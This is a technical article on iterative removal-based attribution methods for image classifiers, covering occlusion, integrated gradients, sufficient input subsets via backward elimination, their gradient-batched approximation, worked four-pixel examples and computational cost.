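# Iterative removal-based attribution for image classifiers

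## Ranking pixels by removing them, once or in rounds

Iterative removal-based attribution is a family of methods for finding which pixels of an image a classifier's decision depends on. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a probability for each class in its training data, such as "goldfish" or "tennis ball". The classifier doesn't explain these probabilities, so a removal-based method tests it from outside by blanking out part of the image, running the classifier again and recording how much the probability changes. An iterative method does this in rounds. In each round, it removes the pixels that matter least, or fixes in place the pixels that matter most, then scores the others again in the changed image. It repeats this until every pixel is ranked.

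Most of the better-known methods score every pixel once, on the original image. These one-pass methods are simpler and usually need less computation, so working in rounds is worthwhile only if it corrects something that a single pass gets wrong. A four-pixel example, after the definitions, shows such an error.

### Confidence, masks and baselines

The confidence f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the class being explained, normally the class it predicted for the full image x. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, instead take f to be the logit, the raw score that the network computes before its last step turns scores into probabilities. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, also advise using the raw score, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so several inputs with the same evidence end up sharing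 a capped total.

Each pixel counts as one feature, although a colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue). Removing a pixel replaces all three at once. A method that scores each value has to combine the three scores into one, and Shrikumar and colleagues did this by summing them.

No pixel can literally leave the image, because the network needs a number at every input. A removed pixel takes a substitute value instead, the baseline b. Sarpong and Commey list the common ones: all zeros, the mean of the data, a sample from the training set, a blurred copy of the image. A mask m records which pixels stay and which go, with mᵢ = 1 where pixel i keeps its own value and mᵢ = 0 where the baseline stands in. The classifier then receives the image

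m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

An attribution map gives every pixel a score for its importance to the decision. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display, a heatmap with red for pixels that raise the output and blue for pixels that lower it. Sorting the scores ranks the pixels but discards how much the scores differ. Several of the standard tests use only this ranking.

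Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 published methods that work by removal and showed that three decisions define each one: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it turns the measurements into an explanation. Working in rounds changes how the method turns the measurements into a map, but can keep the same baseline and measure of confidence.

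### Three one-pass scores

Occlusion is the most direct score. It removes one pixel, or one patch of neighbouring pixels, and takes the drop in confidence:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with pixel i at its baseline value).

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across each test image and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position. In an image of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

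The size of the occluding square greatly affects the map. Ancona and colleagues occluded one image with patches of several sizes, and the map focused on the main subject only with the larger ones. Selvaraju and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried squares from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and judged 35×35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

Occlusion needs one run of the classifier per position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of Zeiler and Fergus's network, has 50,176 positions. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) zeroed a square around every pixel at three sizes (3, 17 and 65 pixels wide), which took around two hours per image across 60 variants of the models. Occlusion is still a one-pass method, however many runs it takes, because it does not rescore the pixels.

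Gradient times input avoids the separate runs. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the confidence changes when pixel i changes slightly, and a network can compute it for all pixels in one forward and one backward pass. The score is

xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

Shrikumar and colleagues explain the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input went to zero. It approximates occlusion with an all-zero baseline and takes little compute, but it is accurate only to the extent that f is linear between the pixel's value and zero.

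Gradient times input often does not reflect how much an input contributes to the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives x a score of 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

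Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the image:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

At α = 0 the input is the baseline (they recommend a black image), and at α = 1 it is the full image. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient calls approximates the integral. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports the flat region in a trained Inception network, a standard image classifier. For most images the output levelled off at about α = 0.2, and the raw scores before the probability step also levelled off, so a gradient at the full image comes from the flat part of the curve.

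### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixels and the confidence depends on the mask like this:

f = 0.7·max(m₁, m₂) + 0.2·m₃ + 0.1·m₄.

The full image has confidence 1.0 and the empty one has 0. Pixels 1 and 2 are redundant, meaning they carry the same evidence. Either one alone supplies the 0.7, and adding the other doesn't raise the confidence.

One-pass occlusion removes each pixel separately from the full image and ranks the pixels by how much the confidence drops. Removing either pixel 1 or pixel 2 leaves the confidence at 1.0, because the two are redundant. The drops for pixels 1 to 4 are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.1, so pixels 3 and 4 rank highest. An image with only those two has a confidence of 0.3, compared with 0.9 for one with only pixels 1 and 3.

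All four drops are correct, but single removals from the full image can't reveal the interaction between pixels 1 and 2, which is the difference between the effect of removing them together (a drop of 0.7) and the sum of their separate effects (0). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the same problem with a small network whose output stops rising once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero, so occlusion and gradient times input both assign zero importance to both inputs.

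Integrated gradients do better on the four pixels. On the path from the empty image to the full one, m₁ and m₂ rise together, and their max has no defined gradient where they are equal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that for networks with ReLU and max functions, the method agrees with its result on smooth approximations. A smooth max splits its slope evenly between two equal inputs, so the scores are 0.35, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1. Gradient times input gives the same scores here with the same smoothing. The top two pixels, 1 and 2, together reach 0.7, which is better than 0.3 but still short of 0.9. Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, prove more generally that features that enter a model only through their maximum all receive the same integrated-gradients score from a zero baseline.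 Copies of one strong feature can therefore fill the top of the ranking.

Whether equal scores are a mistake depends on what the map is for. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two variables with the same role and the same values should receive the same attribution. A map meant to show where the evidence lies should highlight both pixels, but the second copy is unnecessary if the goal is the shortest list of pixels that reproduces the decision. Axiotis and colleagues state that their formulation serves only the latter purpose. Iterative methods mostly find such short lists, and their maps are easy to misread as showing where the evidence lies.

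### Scoring again after each removal

Take pixel 1 out of the example and the confidence becomes 0.7·m₂ + 0.2·m₃ + 0.1·m₄. Pixel 2, whose occlusion score was 0 a moment ago, now has a score of 0.7. A method finds this out only if it measures again. The general loop, in the version that removes pixels, is short:

1. Score every remaining pixel in the current image.
2. Set the k pixels with the lowest scores to the baseline.
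3. Return to step 1 with the changed image, until no pixels remain or the confidence falls below a chosen limit.

One cycle is a round. Three choices turn the loop into a particular algorithm.

The scoring rule can be any of the scores above. The choice determines how much computation each round takes. Occlusion needs one classifier run per remaining pixel, while a gradient needs a single backward pass.

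The batch size k fixes the number of rounds, R, at about p/k for an image with p pixels. With 50,176 pixels and k = 500, the loop takes about 100 rounds. If k = p, the method removes every pixel in the first round and is one-pass again; k = 1 is the exact version, which the next section covers. For values in between, the method doesn't rescore the pixels in a batch as each one is removed, so a batch of two in the example would remove pixels 1 and 2 together. Unlike a patch in occlusion, which is a group of neighbouring pixels removed together to get one score, a batch can include pixels from anywhere in the image.

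Backward elimination starts from the full image and removes the least important pixels first, as in the steps above, while forward selection starts from the baseline image and adds the most important pixels first. Greedy PIG is a forward method. In each round it computes integrated gradients, fixes the top-scoring pixels at their true values, and in the next round lets only the other pixels vary along the path. Axiotis and colleagues, who developed Greedy PIG, call ordinary integrated gradients "one-shot", even when the integral takes many gradient calls.

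The loop ranks the pixels, and this ranking becomes a heatmap when each pixel is scored by the round in which it was removed or added. The highest scores go to the pixels removed last in backward elimination, or added first in forward selection. Scores computed within a round can break ties between pixels in the same batch. Greedy PIG instead uses each pixel's integrated-gradients score from the round in which it was fixed, which preserves some information about how much the pixel matters.

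The colours in a rank map show only each pixel's position in the ranking, so a step from one rank to the next may correspond to a large change in confidence or to none. When two pixels are redundant, one still has to be removed before the other, so in the example pixel 1 may get the coldest colour on the map even though it is exactly equivalent to pixel 2.

### Insertion and deletion curves

There is another procedure that removes pixels in steps, and it is not an attribution method at all. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced it to grade finished maps. (RISE itself is a one-pass method: it runs the classifier on many randomly masked copies of the image and scores each pixel by the average confidence when that pixel is visible.)

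The deletion curve starts from the full image, removes pixels from the most important down, and plots the confidence against the fraction removed. If the map has found the pixels that the decision rests on, the curve drops early, so a small area under it is good. The insertion curve starts from an image without detail, adds pixels in the same order, and a large area is good. For a ranking of p pixels the two areas are

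insertion area = (1/p) · Σ f(only the top i pixels kept), for i = 1 to p,

deletion area = (1/p) · Σ f(the top i pixels removed), for i = 1 to p.

Petsiuk and colleagues use different baselines for insertion and deletion. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image, because pixels pasted onto a plain canvas create sharp outlines that can themselves act as evidence. A classifier might mistake an oval patch for a balloon, for example. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Definitions also vary between papers. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines a deletion curve that removes the least important pixels first and plots the change in output, so it is the mirror image of the paper's insertion curve whenever both use the same baseline.

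The areas for the four-pixel example, with ties going to the lower-numbered pixel, are as follows.

| Ranking, most important first | Confidence as pixels enter | Insertion area | Confidence as pixels leave | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients: 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.825 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.35 |
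| Best set at every size: 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0 | 0.625 |

The order 1, 3, 4, 2 gives the best set at every size because the best single pixel belongs to a best pair, and that pair belongs to a best set of three. Møller and colleagues show that when the best sets nest in this way, the ranking with the largest insertion area always has this property. The best sets in real images may not nest. Even in this example, where they do, the same order has the worst deletion area in the table, because pixel 2 stays until the end and keeps the confidence up.

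Computing a deletion curve doesn't change the ranking, which is complete before the first pixel is removed. If the classifier's confidence is low halfway through, the remaining pixels are not rescored. An integrated-gradients map therefore remains a one-pass map after a thousand deletion steps. Møller and colleagues can estimate the area under the curve from a random sample of its points because each point needs only the ranking and the image. The rounds of an iterative method, however, have to run one after another because each round scores an image that the previous round produced.

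## Removing one pixel at a time

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) used exact backward elimination with a batch size of 1 to find sufficient input subsets (SIS) in *What made you do this?*. An SIS is a small set of pixels that keeps the confidence at or above a chosen threshold τ when every other pixel is at its baseline value. Their baseline is each pixel's mean over the dataset.

Elimination is an older idea. Guyon and colleagues introduced recursive feature elimination in 2002 to pick out genes in cancer data. The user trains a classifier on all features, drops the feature with the smallest weight, retrains and repeats, which produces one list of features for the whole dataset. Carter and colleagues leave the trained classifier unchanged and run the elimination separately on each image, so two images of the same class can keep quite different pixels. Input reduction, from Feng and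 colleagues (2018), likewise works on one text at a time, repeatedly removing the least important word for as long as the prediction stays the same.

One image can contain several sufficient subsets. Carter and colleagues look for a collection of non-overlapping ones that meets three conditions:

- Each subset reaches τ on its own.
- No smaller part of a subset also reaches τ.
- With the whole collection masked, the confidence is below τ.

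An image with p pixels has 2ᵖ subsets, far too many to check, so they use a greedy search that meets these conditions approximately.

### BackSelect, FindSIS and SIScollection

The search consists of three procedures. BackSelect ranks the pixels:

1. Start with S, the set of all pixels under consideration.
2. For each pixel i in S, mask i along with everything already masked, and run the classifier.
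3. Take out of S the pixel whose removal leaves the highest confidence, and put it on top of a stack.
4. Return to step 2 until S is empty.

The last pixel removed is now at the top of the stack. FindSIS starts from the fully masked image and restores pixels from the top of the stack, one by one, until the confidence reaches τ. The restored pixels are the SIS. SIScollection runs both procedures, masks the resulting SIS, and repeats the process on the remaining pixels. It stops when the confidence on all the remaining pixels together is below τ.

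In the four-pixel example, f = 0.7·max(m₁, m₂) + 0.2·m₃ + 0.1·m₄, BackSelect runs as follows, with ties going to the lower-numbered pixel.

| Pixels left | Without 1 | Without 2 | Without 3 | Without 4 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | – | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 2, 3 | – | 0.2 | 0.7 | – | 3 |
| 2 | – | 0 | – | – | 2 |

Pixel 2 stays to the end because of the rescoring in the second row. The classifier's confidence is 0.9 when only the last two pixels, 2 and 3, remain, compared with 0.3 for one-pass occlusion's top two. Reversing the removal order gives the ranking 2, 3, 4, 1, which has an insertion area of 0.9, the same as the best ranking in the earlier table.

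The order alone still hides the redundancy of pixels 1 and 2, but the collection can reveal it. At τ = 0.7, FindSIS restores pixel 2 and stops, so the first SIS is {2}. SIScollection masks it and finds that pixels 1, 3 and 4 still have a confidence of 1.0. A second elimination removes 4, then 3, then 1, which gives the SIS {1}. Pixels 3 and 4 reach only 0.3 together, and the search ends with {2} and {1}, two separate pieces of evidence that are each enough. (Read literally, the printed pseudo-code leaves out the last subset found, which would lose {1}. This is probably a misprint, because one of the paper's two propositions needs that subset.)

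The threshold determines whether the redundancy shows up. At τ = 0.9 the first SIS is {2, 3}, and the remaining pixels, 1 and 4, reach only 0.8, so the collection holds one subset. The subset {1, 3} would also reach 0.9, but it shares pixel 3 with {2, 3}. Carter and colleagues don't allow subsets to overlap, in order to limit the computation and keep the number of subsets per image small enough to read.

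### What the two propositions guarantee

By Proposition 1, removing any single pixel from an SIS lowers the confidence below τ. Suppose FindSIS stops after restoring five pixels. The first four were not enough to reach τ. BackSelect had arrived at those four by trying all five ways of dropping one pixel from the five and keeping the subset with the highest confidence, so the other four subsets fall short too. By the same proposition, the SIS is also the smallest sufficient subset that BackSelect considered.

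BackSelect considers only a tiny share of the possible subsets, though, so it may miss a smaller sufficient one. For example, three pixels a, b and c might give a confidence of 0.8 together, 0.6 for b and c, 0.75 for a alone, and less than 0.6 for every other combination. With τ = 0.7, BackSelect removes pixel a first, because b and c are the pair with the highest confidence, and never tests a by itself. It returns all three pixels, although a alone is sufficient. Proposition 1 still holds, since every pair is below 0.7, but the collection's second condition fails.

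This example needs a classifier whose confidence can rise when pixels are removed, as happens in real networks. Carter and colleagues show the elimination of a handwritten 9 in which the confidence fell below 0.7 partway through and later recovered. Stopping at the first drop would have given a subset with a confidence of 0.700, but the full run found a smaller one with a confidence of 0.704. BackSelect therefore continues until every pixel is gone and leaves FindSIS to apply the threshold, starting from the smallest subsets and working upwards.

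Proposition 2 states that masking the whole collection brings the confidence below τ, unless the collection contains every pixel. This restates SIScollection's stopping rule. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels responsible for the decision must lie within the collection, which is too strong. At τ = 0.9 in the four-pixel example, the collection {2, 3} leaves out pixel 1, which carries exactly the same evidence as pixel 2. The decision depends on having at least one pixel from the collection, but pixels outside it can matter just as much.

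If the baseline image already reaches τ, the classifier would make the same decision for an average input, and the method returns no SIS. Carter and colleagues regard these as default decisions, which are hard to attribute to anything in the image.

### Where greedy elimination succeeds

The greedy search provably finds the right subsets for a few simple kinds of classifier. If the confidence is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the pixels, and the baseline image's confidence is below τ, the collection meets all three conditions. Its first subset also has the highest confidence of any subset of that size. Removing one pixel doesn't change the order of the others here, so rescoring is unnecessary and one-pass occlusion would produce the same ranking.

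In the OR case, the classifier takes the maximum of several detectors, each of which depends on its own group of pixels. If each detector reaches τ when its group is complete and falls below τ when any pixel in the group is missing, SIScollection returns each group as a separate SIS, strongest first. A larger group can therefore come before a smaller one. For example, with f = max(0.7·m₁, 0.8·m₂·m₃) and τ = 0.7, elimination returns {2, 3} before {1}.

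In the AND case, the classifier takes the minimum of the detectors, so it needs all of them. SIScollection then returns a single SIS containing every group. A user can therefore distinguish the two cases by counting the subsets, but not from a ranking of the pixels.

Carter and colleagues prefer backward to forward search because each backward step tests all the remaining pixels together and so accounts for their joint effect. Forward search adds whichever pixel brings the largest immediate gain. Suppose f = 0.9·m₁·m₂ + 0.1·m₃. Starting from the baseline, pixels 1 and 2 each add nothing alone, so forward search picks pixel 3 first and needs all three pixels to reach 0.7. Backward search removes pixel 3 first and keeps the pair. This argument applies to pixels that must be present together to have an effect. Backward search isn't always better, since forward search would have found {1} at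 once in the OR example above.

### Digits, beer reviews and photographs

The paper's image experiment used MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Carter and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, which builds its answer from small local patterns, to 99.1% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. They set τ = 0.7 and ran SIScollection on every test image that the network classified with at least that confidence, which was almost all of them. They then grouped the subsets for each digit by the positions of their pixels. They found eight clusters for the digit 4, one of which consisted of parallel slanted lines, a pattern they found in no other digit.

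They repeated the procedure with a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network with similar accuracy (98.3%). Most clusters for the digit 4 still came from only one of the two networks. The convolutional network mostly relied on short connected strokes, while the perceptron's subsets were spread across the digit. A subset that was sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for the other, so an SIS is evidence about a particular trained model and only weak evidence about what distinguishes a 4 from other digits. The subsets also helped to explain errors. When a 9 was altered so that the network classified it as a 4, the change was hard to see in the image, but the new subsets looked like those of ordinary 4s.

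The paper compares elimination with one-pass methods in a separate experiment on text, using a network that predicts aroma ratings from beer reviews. The one-pass methods were occlusion, integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. Carter and colleagues gave each method's word ranking to FindSIS, so that every resulting subset reached the same threshold.

| Ranking given to FindSIS | Median subset, share of the text | Largest subset |
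|---|---|---|
| Exact elimination | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| One-pass occlusion | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

The comparison with occlusion is the most informative because elimination uses the same score and differs only in recomputing it after each removal. Recomputing the score made the median subset about a quarter shorter. The gain was smaller for two other ratings, from 3.0% to 2.6% for appearance and from 2.8% to 2.4% for palate. These are modest improvements on a measure that elimination directly targets, and they come from text, so the gain on images could be quite different.

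Exact elimination produces very small subsets on photographs. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied it to CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. At τ = 0.99, the average SIS for three standard networks covered 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 pixels.

The location of such pixels can depend on arbitrary details of the procedure. For one of the networks, the pixels that remained longest were concentrated along the bottom edge of the image. The suspected cause was that BackSelect broke ties in a fixed order. When random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth was added to the network's outputs and BackSelect was rerun on 1,000 images, the remaining pixels shifted towards the centre. The subsets were sufficient in both cases, but differences in confidence far too small to matter had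 determined which pixels the map highlighted.

### Formal proof in place of the confidence test

An SIS is sufficient for one baseline, but another replacement value might change the decision. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) replace the confidence test with a proof that covers infinitely many replacements. They use a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, and go through the pixels once, from least to most sensitive. A pixel is released if the verifier can show that the prediction stays the same however the released pixels vary within a range ε. Otherwise it joins the explanation. If the verifier always reaches an answer, no single pixel in the explanation can be released. Like Proposition 1, this is a local guarantee, so a smaller explanation may still exist. The explanations are much larger than an SIS. On MNIST they averaged 181 of 784 pixels and took 175 seconds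 each, even with ε at only 5%, which is too small a range for the proof to cover blanking a pixel out. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which is faster and produces smaller explanations. Scale remains the main obstacle. According to De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, earlier methods could guarantee minimality only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units. On networks with about 230,000, a standard search ran for hours per image without proving that any pixel had to stay. Their own algorithm finds necessary pixels at that size by testing pixels in batches and listing the undecided ones separately. *FAME* (2026) uses approximate bounds on the network's behaviour, and reports smaller and faster explanations than VeriX+ and the first of this kind for a ResNet, a common deep image network, on CIFAR-10.

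### The cost of exact elimination

When n pixels remain, BackSelect needs n runs of the classifier to choose the next one to remove. Ranking all p pixels takes

p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2

runs. FindSIS adds none if BackSelect has stored the confidence after each removal. Exact elimination costs roughly p/2 times as much as one-pass occlusion. Doubling the width and height of an image makes it about 16 times as expensive.

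| Image size | Pixels | Classifier runs for one ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28 (MNIST) | 784 | 307,720 |
| 32×32 (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 524,800 |
| 224×224 | 50,176 | about 1.26 billion |
| 299×299 | 89,401 | about 4.0 billion |

Finding each additional SIS requires another elimination over the remaining pixels. The classifier evaluations within a round are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once. This takes less time but the same amount of computation.

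The search is manageable for CIFAR-10, where it took 30 to 60 seconds per image in the 2020 experiments by Carter and colleagues. At the same number of runs per second, a 299×299 image would take between two and a half and five and a half days, and in practice longer, because each run on a larger image is slower. For ImageNet's larger photographs, they therefore replaced the exact search with Batched Gradient SIS, which ranks the pixels by gradient and removes 100 per round.

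## Ranking by gradient and removing pixels in batches

In Batched Gradient SIS, Carter and colleagues use one gradient to score all the pixels in a round, instead of running the classifier once for each pixel, and then remove a batch of k pixels. The last step, which rebuilds a subset until the classifier's confidence on it reaches τ, still runs the classifier.

### The algorithm step by step

This algorithm uses the mask M = 1 − m, the reverse of the mask m used so far. Mᵢ is 1 where pixel i is missing and 0 where it keeps its value. Each pixel has one entry, so the algorithm always removes its three colour values together. As in exact elimination, the baseline is zero, which is the dataset mean in normalised images. The classifier therefore receives x ⊙ (1 − M).

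Batched Gradient BackSelect ranks the pixels:

1. Start with an empty stack and with M at 0 everywhere, so that the whole image is visible.
2. Compute ∂f(x ⊙ (1 − M))/∂Mᵢ for every pixel i, which takes one forward and one backward pass.
3. Put the k pixels with the largest entries into a batch G.
4. Set M to 1 on those pixels and push G onto the top of the stack.
5. Return to step 2 with the new mask, until M is 1 everywhere.

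Batched Gradient FindSIS works like exact FindSIS, except that it restores pixels one batch at a time from the top of the stack. Carter and colleagues apply the procedure only to images with f(x) ≥ τ, so the search for a first subset always succeeds, at the latest when all pixels have been restored. Batched Gradient SIScollection repeats the two procedures on the remaining pixels, as before.

The printed pseudo-code needs two corrections before it will run as described. SIScollection adds the mask returned by FindSIS to the current mask. The returned mask is 1 outside the subset, so adding it would hide every pixel except the ones that should be hidden. The intended term must be the complement of the returned mask, which is 1 on the subset.

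The other correction is to step 3, where the pseudo-code takes the largest entries over the whole image, including those of pixels that are already missing, which can also be large. If the loop picked a missing pixel again, its mask value would rise to 2 and the classifier would receive −xᵢ, the pixel with its sign flipped. The loop would also never end, because it stops only when every mask value equals 1. A working implementation has to exclude the missing pixels, for example by setting their entries to minus infinity before choosing a batch.

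### Why the largest entries go first

The entry ∂f/∂Mᵢ is the rate at which the confidence changes as pixel i fades from its own value to the baseline. Removing the pixel raises Mᵢ from 0 to 1, so the entry is also a first-order estimate of the resulting change in confidence. For example, an entry of −0.01 means a predicted drop of 0.01. Removing the pixels with the largest signed entries should lower the confidence least or raise it most.

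The method ranks pixels by the signed value of their gradient entries. It first removes pixels that count against the predicted class, which have positive entries, then pixels with little effect, and finally those that support the class. Sorting by absolute value would instead keep a pixel with a strong negative influence almost to the end.

The chain rule connects these entries to gradient times input. Write z = x ⊙ (1 − M) for the current masked image, and let c run over the three colour values of a pixel. Since zᵢ꜀ = xᵢ꜀(1 − Mᵢ),

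∂f/∂Mᵢ = −Σ꜀ xᵢ꜀ · ∂f(z)/∂zᵢ꜀.

For a pixel that is still visible, zᵢ꜀ equals xᵢ꜀, and the right-hand side is the negative of the gradient-times-input score on the current image, summed over the colours. Taking the largest entries therefore removes the pixels with the lowest gradient times input. If the baseline b is not zero, xᵢ꜀ − bᵢ꜀ replaces xᵢ꜀ in the formula.

Each round computes an ordinary one-pass score on a changed image. If k = p, there is only one round, and sorting its scores gives the usual gradient-times-input ranking. The stack alone would lose this ranking because it would hold a single batch containing every pixel. Sarpong and Commey describe gradient times input as integrated gradients from a zero baseline with a single step. Batched Gradient SIS therefore repeats single-step integrated gradients many times, and its only protection against a misleading gradient is recomputing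 the gradient after each batch.

Missing pixels can have large entries because the derivative with respect to the mask multiplies the slope by the original value xᵢ꜀. Gradient times input on the masked image would give these pixels 0, because it multiplies by their current value, which is zero.

### The cost

Carter and colleagues used k = 100 on ImageNet images of 299×299 pixels. The 89,401 pixels fill 894 batches with one left over, so ranking them takes 895 rounds, each with one gradient call.

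Most of the reduction in computation comes from using the gradient. With k = 1, the algorithm would need 89,401 gradient calls, about 45,000 times fewer than the 4.0 billion classifier runs of exact elimination. Batches of 100 cut the number of calls by another factor of 100. A gradient call takes more computation than a classifier run because it adds a backward pass, but the difference is small compared with these reductions. Computation also grows more slowly with image size than in exact elimination. At a fixed k, doubling the width and height quadruples the number of rounds, and each additional subset takes about the same number of rounds again.

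Finding one SIS for each of 32 ImageNet images took one to two minutes, or two to four seconds per image. Carter and colleagues used ten graphics processors but do not say whether all ten worked on the same 32 images. Even if they did, each image would have taken about 20 to 40 seconds of processor time, roughly what exact elimination took on a CIFAR-10 image with 87 times fewer pixels. At the same speed, k = 1 would have taken about two to three hours for the 32 images. Using k = 1 is therefore feasible for a small sample but not for all of ImageNet, which they also ranked.

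### What the approximation gives up

Every subset is still sufficient because FindSIS checks it with the classifier. A bad ranking can only make FindSIS stop later. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the subsets may be larger than those from exact elimination.

Batches account for only a small part of the extra size. FindSIS restores 100 pixels at a time, so the last batch may include up to 99 unnecessary pixels, or 0.11% of the image. The order of removal matters far more. A gradient can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing even one pixel, and for a batch, summing the entries also leaves out interactions between pixels. The sum is exact only for a linear classifier, which Sarpong and Commey note is the only case where gradient times input satisfies completeness.

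The gradient version also loses the guarantee of Proposition 1 that removing any one pixel from an SIS brings the confidence below τ. It estimates the effect of removing each pixel without testing it, so a subset can contain pixels that contribute nothing.

The attribution map also becomes coarser. All 100 pixels in a batch share one rank, so the 89,401 pixels have only 895 different ranks. Sorting each batch by its gradient entries would break the ties, but it would not rescore the pixels.

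### Redundancy in the four-pixel example

The gradient version can miss redundant pixels for reasons other than batch size. In the four-pixel example, f = 0.7·max(m₁, m₂) + 0.2·m₃ + 0.1·m₄, splitting the gradient evenly between the tied pixels 1 and 2 again gives gradient-times-input scores of 0.35, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1.

With k = 1, the loop removes pixel 4, which has the lowest score, and then pixel 3. This leaves pixels 1 and 2, with a confidence of 0.7, whereas exact elimination kept pixels 2 and 3, with a confidence of 0.9. Rescoring made no difference because neither removal changed the scores of the remaining pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 each score 0.35 while both are present, even though removing either one alone would not lower the confidence.

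At τ = 0.9, FindSIS restores pixels 2, 1 and 3, in that order, and returns all three. Pixel 1 is unnecessary, since pixels 2 and 3 reach 0.9 without it. At τ = 0.7, the collection is still {2} and {1}, as in the exact version, because masking pixel 2 gives pixel 1 the whole 0.7 in the next search.

The result depends on how the software handles ties when it computes the gradient of a maximum. In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, *torch.amax* splits the gradient evenly between equal values. *torch.max* does the same when it takes the maximum over all dimensions, but along a single dimension it passes the whole gradient to one of the tied elements. If that element is pixel 1, the scores for pixels 1 to 4 are 0.7, 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The method then removes pixel 2 first and keeps pixels 1 and 3 to the end, with a confidence of 0.9.

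Like max(m₁, m₂), both m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂ and 1 − ReLU(1 − m₁ − m₂) equal 1 if at least one of the two pixels is present and 0 if neither is, so they describe the same classifier on every possible mask. Exact elimination can't distinguish the three formulas because it only runs the classifier with pixels fully present or fully absent. A gradient also depends on how the confidence changes when pixels are partly present.

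| Formula for pixels 1 and 2 | Gradient times input, pixels 1 to 4 | Top two in one pass | Last two with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(m₁, m₂), gradient split evenly | 0.35, 0.35, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 and 2 (0.7) | 1 and 2 (0.7) |
| max(m₁, m₂), gradient to pixel 1 | 0.7, 0, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 and 3 (0.9) | 1 and 3 (0.9) |
| m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂ | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 and 4 (0.3) | 2 and 3 (0.9) |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − m₁ − m₂) | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 and 4 (0.3) | 3 and 4 (0.3) |

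Removing pixels in rounds helps only with the formula m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, and only when k = 1. In this formula, the score of pixel 2 rises to 0.7 once pixel 1 is removed.

With the ReLU formula, removing pixel 1 makes the ReLU's input exactly 0, where the function's slope jumps. At such a point, PyTorch uses the smallest possible gradient for a convex function, which is 0 here. Pixel 2 therefore still has a score of 0 and is removed next, which drops the confidence from 1.0 to 0.3.

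Exact ties like these should be rare in a trained network, but they are extreme cases of a more common problem. The slope at a pixel's current value can poorly predict how the output changes when the pixel is removed.

### Subset sizes on ImageNet

For Inception v3 at τ = 0.9, the average subset covered 9.14% of the image, or about 8,200 pixels. The size varied greatly between the 1,000 classes. Subsets averaged 40.0% of the pixels for images classified as "English foxhound" and 28.4% for "bee eater", but 1.1% for "bearskin" and 1.3% for "bath towel". These class averages cover only the 23,080 validation images that the network classified with at least 90% confidence.

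The average subset size on CIFAR-10 was 2.2% to 2.5% with exact elimination, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of the approximation alone, because the networks, image sizes and thresholds also differed. Running both algorithms on the same images would isolate that effect. Carter and colleagues did run the gradient version on the CIFAR-10 test set, but they report where those subsets lie and not their average size.

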